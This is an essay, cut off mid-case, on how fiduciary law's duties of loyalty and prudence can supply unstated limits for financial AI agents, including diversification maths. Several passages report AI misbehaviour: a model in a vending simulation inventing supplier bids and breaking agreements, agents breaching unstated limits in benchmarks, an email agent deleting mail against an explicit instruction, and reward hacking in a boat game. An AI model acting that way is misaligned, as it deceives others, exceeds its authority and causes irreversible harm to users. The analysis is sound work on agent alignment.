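# Fiduciary duty as a source of unstated constraints for financial AI agents

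## What is a fiduciary, and what does the idea have to do with AI agents?

A fiduciary is a person or firm that has discretion over someone else's affairs and a legal duty to use it for that person's benefit. Trustees, company directors and investment advisers are fiduciaries. The law requires them to be loyal and prudent instead of trying to list everything they may and may not do, and courts decide afterward whether a particular decision met that requirement. AI systems now give investment advice, place trades and make payments. As with human advisers, the people who hand over their money cannot write down everything they expect.

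Take a client with $400,000 of retirement savings and ten years to go before she retires. She connects her account to a financial AI agent, meaning an AI system that gives investment advice or itself trades, pays or allocates money for someone. She types one instruction: "grow my savings as much as you can". She means it, though not literally. She also expects the agent to:

- spread the money, so that the failure of one company cannot ruin her;
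- take no hidden commissions, either for itself or for the firm behind it;
- keep fees and trading costs down;
- stay within the task, which rules out borrowing in her name or moving money from her other accounts;
- ask her when the instruction leaves something important open.

Each of these is an implicit constraint, a limit on acceptable conduct that she expects but has not stated, and probably would not state to a human adviser either. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a very similar case, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had proposed that task as a test of what AI can do. Kolt points out that the instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, what transactions it may enter, how it may market its goods or when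 it must ask the user for consent.

### Who the fiduciaries are and what they owe

The person an agent acts for is called the principal. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. In a trust, the corresponding person is the beneficiary. The trustee holds legal title to the property but must manage it for the beneficiary, who usually cannot give the trustee orders.

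Company directors also owe fiduciary duties in how they run the company. So do investment advisers, under a US federal statute of 1940, and managers of private pension plans, under a 1974 statute known as ERISA. Lawyers are fiduciaries too, and in many places so are doctors. According to *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023), people in all these roles have power to harm those they serve. Nobody can acquire the expertise of every professional they might need, so people entrust their money, health or legal affairs to specialists. Not everyone who deals in other people's investments is a fiduciary, however. US brokers who recommend securities to retail customers, for example, are subject to a separate standard of conduct.

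The duty of loyalty is the duty to act for the principal and not for oneself or a third party. Its main target is the conflict of interest, a situation in which the adviser or its provider gains from a choice that may be worse for the client. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser must either eliminate such a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, is the US regulator of investment advisers.)

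The duty of prudence, also called the duty of care, is the duty to act with the care, skill and caution of a reasonable person in the same role. For an adviser, this duty applies before any money moves. The SEC expects an adviser to ask a retail client about her finances, goals, investment experience and understanding of financial matters. A comprehensive financial plan generally requires more information, including her income, debts, marital status, tax status and insurance. The adviser may have to ask again when circumstances change, for instance after learning that the client has retired.

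By this standard, the client's one sentence gives the agent little information. The agent has her balance, her time horizon and her goal of growth. It has no information on whether she has a pension, a mortgage or a sick husband, or on how she would cope if the account halved in value. A human adviser who invested the whole $400,000 on that basis would very likely have breached the duty, whatever the market did next.

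### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes what is required before anyone acts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where only a driver's speed determines whether they broke the law. A standard, such as "drive reasonably" or "be prudent", leaves what is required to be decided when someone judges the case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines the difference by this timing and treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, so a rule may be one line or a hundred pages long.

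Rules prohibit some reasonable conduct and fail to prevent some harmful conduct. Suppose the client had told her agent never to hold more than 10 percent of her savings in one company. The agent could obey by buying shares in ten banks that would all fail in the same crisis. It might also have to sell a holding that had grown to 11 percent, even if waiting a week would save her a large tax bill. A standard such as "invest prudently" handles both situations better, but it gives the agent much less guidance in advance and gives anyone checking its work much less to measure.

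Loyalty and prudence are open-ended standards, but courts and legislatures make them more definite by deriving subsidiary rules, which are specific requirements for a particular field. Benthall and Shekman list several for trustees, who must keep records, incur only reasonable costs and not mix trust property with their own. Fiduciary law therefore combines a growing body of fairly definite rules with a broad duty that covers whatever the rules do not.

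When the SEC published its draft interpretation of investment advisers' fiduciary duty in 2018, some commenters asked it to set out the duty in rule text. The SEC declined, reasoning that a broad principle lets advisers meet the duty in the context of their own services, which range from a single financial plan for a one-time fee to continuous management of a large fund. An adviser and a client may agree on a narrower or wider service, and the duty adjusts to it, but the client cannot waive the duty altogether.

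Fiduciary law also differs from country to country. Australian courts treat fiduciary duties only as prohibitions, while Canadian courts also impose duties to act. Most of the law discussed below is American, with English cases where a doctrine began in England.

### What an AI agent pursues

Objective specification means stating what an AI system is to pursue and within what limits, whether through instructions, training or programming. The difficulty is easiest to see in a system that only maximizes a number. Suppose the client's agent ranks investment plans by expected final balance, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One plan is a broad fund that returns 7 percent a year, which would turn her $400,000 into about $787,000 after ten years. The other is a single start-up with a one-in-ten chance of multiplying her money by 25 and a nine-in-ten chance of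 losing all of it. The start-up's expected balance is 0.1 × 25 × $400,000, or $1,000,000, so the agent ranks it above the fund.

The agent puts all the money into the start-up. Any split would have an expected balance between $787,000 and $1,000,000, and every dollar in the fund would lower the score. The agent is following its objective correctly, but the objective contains no term for the client's wish not to be poor at 65, so the agent accepts a 90 percent chance of that poverty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Kolt quotes, regards this as one of the most common ways objectives go wrong. People leave out something they care about, and the system often finds a solution that sets the missing thing "to an extreme value".

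Few current agents are bare maximizers of this sort. Most run on a language model, which is trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and avoid certain conduct. Such a model has learned from a great deal of ordinary financial advice and may well suggest a diversified fund unprompted. Its objective is harder to pin down because several parties have shaped it.

The developer trains the model. The deployer is the firm that offers the agent to users, whether or not it trained the model, and the user is the person who gives the agent its task. In the client's case, the deployer might be a brokerage that licenses a model from an AI company, connects it to a trading system and writes standing instructions that she never sees. Any of the three may leave something out, and the deployer may also add something, such as a preference for the brokerage's own funds. Lange (2026), in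 *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that where developer and deployer are separate firms, the duties should fall on whoever controls the relevant choice, though who owes them in law is a separate question.

Tests suggest that agents built on language models still take money goals too literally. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which models operate vending machines for a year. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a version in which the instruction was to maximize the final bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of models from Google ($5,478) and OpenAI ($3,591), by reading the instruction more literally than they did. A later model, Claude Opus 5, reached a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports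 that it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

The comparison with the client is not exact. The victims in the simulation were suppliers, rivals and customers, while the machine's owner did well. A fiduciary owes duties to the principal, so loyalty to the owner would not by itself have prevented all of the harm. Ordinary law on fraud and consumer protection would have to prevent some of it.

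Two benchmarks test unstated limits more systematically. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 48 computer tasks, each in a fully specified version and in six versions with some of the information made vague or removed. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the request stated the limits, agents completed 77.0 percent of runs and kept to the limits in 98.7 percent. When the limits were removed, they completed 77.5 percent and kept to the limits in 4.7 percent. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would not have noticed the violations.

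The agents also seldom asked for clarification. Across the six incomplete versions, they did so in roughly one run in ten under three of the harnesses and about one in four under the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every such request had received a full answer, compliance in the runs without stated limits would have risen only to 9.4 percent.

These figures need careful interpretation because the tasks were not financial and a sensible person would not always have assumed the missing limits. In one scheduling task, the researchers deleted a ban on accessing certain information and then scored the agent against it anyway. A human newcomer might have broken that limit too. The 4.7 percent shows that agents do not reliably guess or ask about limits they haven't been given, which is a weaker finding than that they ignore common sense.

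*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests something closer to common sense. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wrote 205 scenarios around everyday phone and computer requests, such as deleting old documents to free up space, where the user plainly does not mean active projects or files that have no backup. Two independent experts checked that each hidden requirement was a shared expectation and that an agent could discover it by looking around. The best of the 16 models tested met every requirement in 48.3 percent of scenarios. Any scenario that all the leading models passed was discarded, so this result does not give an everyday failure rate, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the requirements were fair, and for every scenario they kept, at least one leading model could meet all of them.

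Most of the client's five expectations are of this second kind. People in finance would recognize them, and fiduciary law has a counterpart for each. Some of that law already applies to software. The SEC holds automated advisers ("robo-advisers") to the same fiduciary duty as other registered advisers. The SEC also says this duty requires an adviser "to adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". This is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

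Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents in general should meet a standard like the one for lawyers and investment managers. Benthall and Shekman have the narrower, more practical aim of developing a procedure for designing and auditing AI systems that uphold their operators' duties. Kolt uses agency law mainly to analyze the problem. Under the Restatement, an agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants and must sometimes ask. The duty of loyalty means the principal need not attach a list of prohibitions to every instruction.

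The client needs that relief, but it is not clear that she can get it from software in the same way. Kolt thinks translating loyalty into terms for AI agents is far from straightforward and, at some level, is the alignment problem itself. A brokerage can easily write "act loyally and prudently" into its agent's instructions, but it would then have to find out whether the agent does so when the brokerage earns more from its own funds.

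## How can a broad duty replace a complete list of instructions?

A brokerage that instructs its agent to "act loyally and prudently" is copying a technique that works reasonably well between people. The instruction gives almost no detail about what to buy or when to ask. A human fiduciary can still follow it because long practice has given the words meaning and because a court may later decide what they required in a particular case.

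Economists explain the technique by noting that the agreement between client and fiduciary is nearly always an incomplete contract, meaning one that does not say what to do in every situation. As Sitkoff (2013), a Harvard scholar of trust law, points out, nobody can foresee every situation, and writing instructions even for the foreseeable ones is rarely feasible. A client with the expertise to write out exactly how to manage $400,000 through a banking crisis would also hardly need an adviser, and an adviser who had to follow her instructions exactly could not respond when conditions changed.

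### The bargain the parties never made

Leaving the adviser free to decide exposes the client to abuse, and *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) explains why the obvious protections do not help enough. Watching the adviser does little good, since the client hired him because she lacks the skill to judge his work. Results are an unreliable measure, since a portfolio may fall simply because the market fell. Paying him a share of the gains narrows the gap between his interests and hers but does not close it. Sitkoff's example is a real estate agent on a 5 percent commission, who has no reason to spend $100 of effort to raise a house's price by $1,000 because the agent's share of the increase is only $50. The owner could remove that conflict completely only by selling the house to the agent, which would end the agency relationship.

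Fiduciary law lets the fiduciary act and lets the principal challenge the decision afterward. The court then in effect completes their contract by asking whether the fiduciary did what both would have agreed to if they had foreseen the circumstances. The two parties therefore need to negotiate in advance only the matters that are important and likely enough to be worth the effort.

*Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993), by Easterbrook and Fischel, translated into Spanish as *Contrato y obligación fiduciaria*, gives the best-known version of this account. They describe a client who wants a result, such as a high return or a won lawsuit, but has little idea how to get it. The specialist cannot sensibly promise particular steps, so he promises loyalty and care. If a dispute arises, they argue, the court should supply the term both sides would have chosen if they had been fully informed and able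 to bargain at no cost.

If asked, the client would clearly have refused to let her agent put everything into one start-up, and the provider would have lost little by promising not to. A promise to consult her before every $20 trade would also protect her, but she would probably not want the interruptions, let alone pay for them. Easterbrook and Fischel insist on counting the cost of such protections. Advisers who must provide more protection than clients value will charge for it, just as landlords would charge for the extra space if a court required every apartment to have three bedrooms. On this view, implicit constraints include only the limits that the client would have thought worth paying for.

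Other terms are much harder to settle this way. In 1988 the SEC considered the case of a customer who had placed an order with the brokerage E.F. Hutton to sell shares at a stated price. Hutton sold its own shares at that price first, and the agreement didn't say whether it could. Three commissioners presumed that a broker may not do this unless the customer has agreed to the practice or knows of it. Two dissented, presuming the opposite. All five were experts, and Easterbrook and Fischel praise both sides for asking what would serve the parties jointly.

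Klass (2016), in *What If Fiduciary Obligations Are Like Contractual Ones?*, gives a reason to expect such splits. The best mix of duties depends on facts that nobody has, such as the parties' appetite for risk and how far reputation already restrains the fiduciary. Without those facts, it is easy to invent a story that supports the rule one already prefers. Klass also stresses that the imagined parties are perfectly rational and perfectly informed, so the method finds what would benefit the client, which may differ from what she would have said. For example, a client who is fond of her former employer might want to keep a third of her savings in its shares, while a perfectly rational version of her would sell most of them. Anyone who tells an AI agent to do "what the client would have agreed to" therefore has to decide whether they mean the actual client or the perfectly rational one.

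A broad principle may still be useful to people who never go to court. In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2019) model a buyer and a seller whose contract works well until something abnormal happens and they must change the service. Each expects the other to be reasonable, but each judges reasonableness in their own favor, and the resulting resentment is costly. Frydlinger and Hart argue that writing principles such as loyalty and equity into the contract can help.

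### A contract term, or a consequence of power?

Klass quotes Easterbrook and Fischel's conclusion: "Fiduciary duties are not special duties; they have no moral footing." If the duty is only a term the parties left out, they should be free to write a different one.

Other scholars believe the duty comes from holding power over someone else's affairs. Frankel, in *fiduciary duties*, a dictionary entry, traces the duties and their remedies to equity, a branch of law that English courts developed alongside the common law of contract and damages. Equity requires a fiduciary to surrender a wrongful profit even when the client has lost nothing. Miller, in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, lists parents and guardians among the fiduciaries, and a small child has made no bargain with either. Miller rejects deriving the duty from contract or any other part of private law. He regards the fiduciary's power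 as the beneficiary's own legal capacity, exercised by someone else, so only the beneficiary has a claim to what it yields. Lionel Smith emphasizes judgment, arguing that a person who decides on another's behalf must decide for that other's purposes.

In most cases the two accounts lead to the same duties, partly because they depend on the same facts. Larry Ribstein, whom Laby cites among the contract theorists, thought a fiduciary duty arises where an owner delegates "open-ended management power over property". The accounts differ on how much the parties can waive. Easterbrook and Fischel wrote that everything in trust law can be varied in advance. Sitkoff shares their economic approach but says this is an error. Under the trust document in *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), the trustees' decisions were "not subject to review by any court". The Delaware Supreme Court reviewed them anyway, reasoning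 that a trustee with no enforceable obligation is more like an owner than a trustee.

Suppose the client's brokerage puts two clauses into its terms of service. The first allows the agent to buy the brokerage's own funds, which pay the brokerage more. The second waives any objection to how the agent uses her money. For Easterbrook and Fischel, both clauses bind her if she really agreed to them. Sitkoff would uphold the first if the brokerage told her everything material, acted in good faith and gave her a fair deal, but would reject the second. Miller and Smith would also reject the second, because the brokerage would still be making decisions about her money without being accountable to anyone.

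Sitkoff gives two economic reasons for a core of fiduciary duty that nobody can waive. Informed clients would almost never give up this core, so if a contract waives it, the client usually did not understand the waiver. Outsiders also need to know what kind of relationship they are dealing with, and a "trustee" who owes nothing would mislead them. He concedes that a few sophisticated principals might have good reasons to waive more, and that the rule is paternalistic toward them. Theorists who base fiduciary duty on power over another person's affairs do not need to make this concession, because the affairs still belong to the principal, however wealthy the principal is.

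The disagreement matters less for a retail client than it appears. Klass shows that Easterbrook and Fischel's imagined bargain leads to full freedom of contract only if they add a premise, either that real people know their own interests better than courts do or that their choices deserve respect whatever the result. Neither premise is very persuasive for someone who clicked "accept" on forty pages of terms. An AI agent should therefore not treat those terms as a standing instruction that cancels the duty.

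### When a detailed rule is worth writing

Even if nobody can waive its core, a broad duty is expensive to apply. In Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards, which one costs less depends mainly on how often the same question comes up. For example, if drafting a detailed rule costs a regulator $1 million more than announcing a standard, and judging each dispute costs $50,000 more under the standard, the two cost the same after 20 disputes and the rule is cheaper after that. If only three disputes arise, the rule costs $850,000 more overall.

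A more realistic comparison also includes the cost of wrong answers and of legal advice. Rules produce some wrong answers that a judge applying a standard would have avoided. If those errors cost an average of $10,000 per dispute, the rule saves only $40,000 per dispute and needs 25 disputes to recover its drafting cost. If they average $50,000 or more, the rule never recovers it. But people have to work out what a standard requires before they act. If 2,000 advisers would each spend $500 more on legal advice under the standard, the rule has recovered its drafting cost before anyone sues. In Kaplow's analysis, people are also more likely to follow a requirement when they can find out cheaply what it is.

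This arithmetic helps explain why fiduciary law has accumulated so many subsidiary rules for recurring situations. Trustees must collect and protect the trust's property and tell beneficiaries in advance about significant or unusual transactions. Agents must guard the principal's confidences. Company directors may not take for themselves a business opportunity that the company could have used. The requirement to diversify investments also grew out of the duty of prudence. Sitkoff notes that a beneficiary who can point to the rule on record keeping does not have to prove from first principles that prudence requires records.

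If there were only specific rules, a dishonest fiduciary could also read them to find the gaps. A broad duty removes most of the benefit of finding a gap, because the principal can still invoke loyalty or care against harmful conduct that no rule mentions. When many fiduciaries find the same gap, courts or legislatures can write a new rule to close it.

Combining detailed rules with a broad duty seems to suit software. An agent with a million clients will meet the common situations constantly, so detailed rules for those should quickly be worth writing. An agent that searches hard for the highest score is also unusually likely to find whatever the rules omit, which a broad duty can cover.

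### How an agent should read an instruction

The broad duty also affects how an agent should interpret its instructions. Under the current Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. This includes steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. An agent who knows what the principal meant by an instruction must follow that meaning. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in the agent's position would in context, and that context expressly includes the agent's fiduciary duty.

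Following an instruction literally can therefore be unsafe. A client who says "Grow my savings as much as you can" authorizes her agent to sell one fund to buy another, since it could hardly invest otherwise. She does not thereby authorize it to take out a loan in her name, even though borrowing might raise her expected balance. A human agent who took out the loan would have broken a duty even if the investment made money.

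The agent's belief must be reasonable when it acts, so it must read an old instruction in light of what the principal wants now. If a client asked for an aggressive portfolio in January and mentioned in June that she had lost her job, the January instruction would no longer be enough to establish what she wants, and a careful agent would ask her.

A different kind of failure occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was sorting her email with OpenClaw, agent software that ran on a computer in her home. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected her real one, the agent began deleting messages. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot that includes a command to trash everything older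 than February 15 except messages on a list to keep. The agent had labeled this command a "nuclear option". Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Reports disagree about how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200, Goldman (2026) writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. According to Yue's explanation in the database entry, her real inbox was much larger, and the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a long session so the model can continue. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterward replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset."

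Yue had anticipated this situation and written an instruction to cover it, so her contract with the agent, loosely speaking, had no gap here. A human assistant who lost her note would have no defense in agency law, because nobody could reasonably believe that she wanted a mass deletion she had never approved. Her messages telling the agent to stop would have ended any remaining authority.

The case suggests a second use for a broad duty, as a fallback when an instruction goes missing. Even without the note, a careful assistant would have asked before deleting so much of someone's mail. A standing instruction to act prudently, stored where compaction could not remove it, might have prompted the agent to ask. Software that blocks every deletion until the user approves it would have been more dependable.

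In a later article, Miller separates the rules that give a fiduciary powers from the equitable duties that govern their use. OpenClaw had the power to delete emails because Yue had connected it to her inbox, but it had no authority to do so. Similarly, a financial agent with the password to a brokerage account has no authority to do most of what it technically could.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

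*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the economics of contracts to AI design. It begins with the reward function, which assigns a value to every action a system might take in every situation and so determines what the system learns to pursue during training. A complete contract would likewise set a human agent's reward for every action in all circumstances. Both are incomplete in practice. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it circled around the targets that earned points and never finished the race.

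They then match the reasons why contracts have gaps with reasons why reward functions do.

| Source of the gap | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | The parties do not think of every situation | The designer does not think of every side effect |
| Cost | More terms would take too much thought and drafting | A fuller reward would take too much engineering |
| Practical limits | A court could not observe or verify the relevant fact | No known training method can teach the relevant distinction |
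| Expected information | The parties plan to renegotiate, or to let a court decide | The designer plans to revise the reward, or to let others complete it |
| Strategy | One side keeps quiet about a gap that favors it | The designer hides some information so that the system learns more general lessons |

They conclude from this that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Designers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward function, as contract economists look for the best incomplete contract.

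One result from that literature is that when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, a strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the other. Schools may therefore do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores, and mechanics paid per repair may recommend repairs that nobody needs. A portfolio's return last year is easy to score, but its fit with the client's life is not, so training a financial agent less intensively on returns could produce a better adviser.

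Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is that courts, customs and other people's opinions fill the remaining gaps in a human worker's contract with implied terms. The worker can work out roughly what these terms are. In an example they borrow, a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase. Her contract does not mention vases either, but she knows that she might have to pay for the breakage, lose her job or feel ashamed.

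Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that copying a community's present values into the machine would not reproduce this ability, because the right answer varies too much. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, nobody cares about the vase. But if the patients consider the vase sacred, they may care more about it than about the delay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want systems that can predict how the relevant community would judge an action in its context, and that count predicted condemnation against the action. They treat this as a different research problem from learning one person's preferences.

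### How far the parallel holds

The comparison explains well why nobody can write the client's whole list, but it fits conflicts of interest less exactly. A human adviser has personal financial needs and ambitions, and contract economics is largely about keeping those from distorting the work. An AI system's goals come from its training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this difference themselves and answer that once the trained goal diverges from what the human wants, the two are in conflict anyway. That may be right, but finance also has a more familiar conflict, because the brokerage that deploys the agent wants fees. The ordinary theory of fiduciary duty applies directly to the brokerage.

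Sitkoff's agency problem depends on a principal who cannot easily see what the agent does. But a deployer can record every order and message an AI agent sends, so the difficulty becomes judging the agent's conduct. The record helps the client only if someone with the necessary skill reads it on her behalf.

Changes in the technology since 2018 partly support their proposal. They had in mind systems that learned from a designer's reward and knew nothing about vases. Current language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, and most could explain why the worker walks around the vase. The results of *Implicit Intelligence* suggest that the larger problem now is applying such knowledge reliably during a task.

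A model may also have absorbed the wrong norms for this purpose. Plenty of financial writing is sales material, and an agent that predicts what the industry would tolerate may conclude that a discreet commission is normal. Fiduciary law sets a higher standard. In a 1928 opinion that Sitkoff quotes, Judge Benjamin Cardozo held trustees to "something stricter than the morals of the market place". A financial agent would need to predict how a court would judge a fiduciary, rather than what most people in the business would accept.

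The prediction also has to affect what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that fines and lost reputation are hard to transfer to a machine, so they look to guilt and shame, the penalties people impose on themselves. The software equivalent would be a negative weight on actions that the system expects the community to condemn. But the designer has to build that weight into the system's objective and train it from examples, and it can be misspecified like any other part.

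## How did the duty of prudence come to require diversification?

The client's first unstated requirement was that her agent spread her money so that one company's failure could not ruin her. American trust law now requires trustees to diversify unless they have a good reason not to. For most of its history, though, the duty of prudence discouraged trustees from buying shares at all and gave those who did an incentive not to diversify.

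### Lists of safe investments

In 1720 shares in the South Sea Company, an English trading company, soared and then collapsed. Afterward, the Court of Chancery, which supervised English trusts, settled on a list of investments it would presume proper. Legislatures in England and across the United States later put broader versions of this list into statutes (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017, *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*). These "legal lists" favored government bonds and first mortgages and tended to leave out shares.

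A list is easy to follow and easy to check. It also suited a period when the law protected people from their agents mainly by limiting the agents' powers. But a trustee who could not buy shares could not buy them even when they would have benefited the trust. The lists also protected against default, a borrower's failure to repay, but not against inflation. Suppose a trustee complies with the list by putting $100,000 into a government bond, and the trust spends the interest. If prices rise by 4 percent a year, the $100,000 that the government repays after twenty years will buy only what about $46,000 buys today.

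In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), the highest court of Massachusetts rejected the list in favor of a standard, telling trustees to "observe how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs". Trustees were to seek lasting investments rather than speculate, and to weigh both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital. Lawyers call this the prudent man rule. Most states did not replace their lists with it until the mid-twentieth century, after the American Bankers Association sponsored a model statute based on *Amory*.

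### One investment at a time

The prudent man rule in principle allowed a court to consider everything about a trust, but courts drew general lessons from earlier cases and came to treat whole categories of investment as "speculative" and therefore imprudent. By 1959, more than a century after *Amory*, they had rebuilt much of the list. Under that year's edition of the Restatement of Trusts, it was presumed improper to buy shares in a company without regular earnings and dividends, to buy securities with borrowed money or to buy discounted bonds. Government bonds and first mortgages were ordinarily proper.

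Courts also judged each investment separately. Suppose a trustee divided $400,000 equally among twenty companies, one of which failed while the other nineteen rose by 10 percent. The trust would then hold $418,000, a gain of 4.5 percent. The beneficiary could still sue over the $20,000 that went into the failed company, and after the failure a court could easily conclude that the investment had been too risky from the start. The soundness of the portfolio as a whole was no defense. Each additional risky company gave the beneficiary another possible claim, so a cautious trustee bought government bonds.

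### What spreading the money does

The economic case against this approach rests on a short calculation. Suppose each stock has an expected return of 8 percent a year and a volatility of 40 percent, and every pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.25. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly return, which measures how widely the return varies around its average. Correlation is 1 when two stocks always move together and 0 when their movements are unrelated.

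The variance of a portfolio is the square of its volatility. For N of these stocks held in equal amounts, it has two parts. The stocks' own variances, each 0.40² or 0.16, contribute 0.16/N in total. The tendency of each pair to move together contributes 0.16 × 0.25 × (1 − 1/N). Adding the two gives:

variance = 0.16 × (0.25 + 0.75/N)

A portfolio of one stock has a variance of 0.16 and a volatility of 40 percent. With twenty stocks, the variance is 0.046 and the volatility about 21 percent. Adding more stocks reduces volatility very little, because the variance never falls below 0.04, a volatility of 20 percent.

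The table applies this to the client's $400,000 over ten years, using the standard lognormal approximation with continuously compounded returns. Her expected balance is about $890,000 in every row.

| Number of stocks | Volatility | Median balance | Chance of ending below $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $400,000 | 29% |
| 5 | 25% | $646,000 | 7% |
| 20 | 21% | $707,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 20% | $724,000 | 2% |

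The median is the balance that she has an even chance of beating. It falls as volatility rises because a gain does not make up for a loss of the same percentage. For example, a 40 percent gain followed by a 40 percent loss leaves 84 cents of each dollar. In this approximation, the median grows at the expected return minus half the variance. For one stock, that is 8 percent minus 8 percent, so the median does not grow. The average is still $890,000 because there is a small chance of an enormous gain. For twenty stocks, the median grows at 5.7 percent a year.

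An agent that maximizes her expected balance is indifferent between one stock and twenty if all have the same expected return. In practice, its estimates for different companies would almost never be exactly equal. If it expected a return of 8.1 percent from one company and 8 percent from the others, it would put everything into that one. Her expected balance would rise by about $9,000, but her median balance would fall by about $303,000. The start-up in the earlier example was an obvious gamble, but the same objective also leads to concentration in ordinary shares, here because of a difference of a tenth of a percentage point that could easily be an estimation error.

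Financial economists divide the variance into two kinds of risk. The 0.04 that remains however many stocks she holds is market risk, and investors generally have to accept more of it to get a higher expected return. The rest, 0.12 for one stock and 0.006 for twenty, is idiosyncratic risk, which comes from events at particular companies, such as a lawsuit or a failed product. This risk is generally uncompensated, meaning that an investor who concentrates takes it on for no extra expected return. Someone who holds only one stock might want a lower price to make up for the risk, but diversified buyers, who bear little of it, will outbid them.

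By the same formula, a portfolio of ten of the stocks above has a volatility of 23 percent. The ten banks the agent bought in the earlier example would have a volatility of 34 percent if their correlation were 0.7.

### Judging the whole portfolio

Scholars and practitioners began to press for reform on these grounds in the late 1970s. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, adopted their view in 1992 in its Restatement (Third) of Trusts. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, followed in 1994 with the Uniform Prudent Investor Act. By 2006 every state had replaced the prudent man rule with the prudent investor rule by enacting the Act or something similar.

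Under the Act, courts evaluate an investment "in the context of the trust portfolio as a whole". Florida's version provides that no investment is "taken alone, prudent or imprudent". Trustees may buy any kind of property, but they must diversify. Maine's version makes an exception where a trustee reasonably decides that "special circumstances" make an undiversified portfolio better for the trust's purposes. Such circumstances might include a large tax bill on a sale or a family business that the trust exists to preserve.

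The Act does not specify how much market risk a trustee should take. Its official comment contrasts a trust for "an elderly widow of modest means" with one that accumulates money for a rich young heir, who can afford much larger losses. The Restatement adds that trustees can harm beneficiaries by being too cautious, a possibility the legal lists did not address.

Professional trustees spell out what this open standard requires for each account in an investment policy statement, which records how much risk the account can bear, what the money is for and the range within which each type of asset should stay. Suppose the client's statement called for half stocks and half bonds, and her stocks then rose from $200,000 to $300,000. The trustee would move $50,000 from stocks to bonds to restore the balance. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a trustee must keep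 monitoring investments and remove imprudent ones. According to the Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator of national banks, a bank without an investment policy statement "invites a presumption of imprudent conduct". A financial AI agent could draft the same kind of statement with the client before investing, which would bring out most of what her one-sentence instruction left unsaid.

The Act covers costs in one sentence. In the Wisconsin Legislature's version, a fiduciary's spending must be "appropriate and reasonable" given what the trust owns, what it is for and how skilled the fiduciary is. A fee of one percentage point a year would cut the client's expected balance from $890,000 to about $805,000. Unlike market risk, a fee does not in itself raise the expected return.

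The Act also ended an older rule that trustees could not delegate investment decisions. A trustee who doesn't know how to estimate a correlation may now hire someone who does. According to Palisades Hudson, an advisory firm, the trustee must still choose the manager with care, set the terms of the work and review it periodically.

An accounting rule hindered the reform. Many trusts pay their income to one person for life and leave the principal to others. Interest and dividends counted as income, while a rise in a share's price counted as principal. A trustee might therefore buy bonds just to produce a decent income for a widow, even if a different mix of investments would have served all the beneficiaries better. Every state but one has since changed its law, either by letting trustees reclassify returns or by letting them pay out a fixed percentage of the trust's value.

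### Three trusts and one stock

New York's version of the Act took effect in 1995, but the state's courts could already hold a fiduciary liable for concentrating investments under the older rule. In *Estate of Janes, Matter of* (1997), the New York Court of Appeals considered the estate of Rodney Janes, a businessman and former state senator who died in May 1973. He left a 72-year-old widow and a $2.5 million stock portfolio. About 71 percent of the portfolio was in 13,232 shares of Eastman Kodak, the photography company, worth about $135 each.

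The bank that administered the estate jointly with his widow planned to sell some of the shares to raise cash and to keep the rest. It discussed the plan with Mrs. Janes once, in September 1973. She had never had a job or any business training, and the bank's officers went through none of the considerations she needed to make an informed decision. Kodak stood at about $139 at the time. It fell to $109 by the end of the year, $63 a year later and $40 by March 1978.

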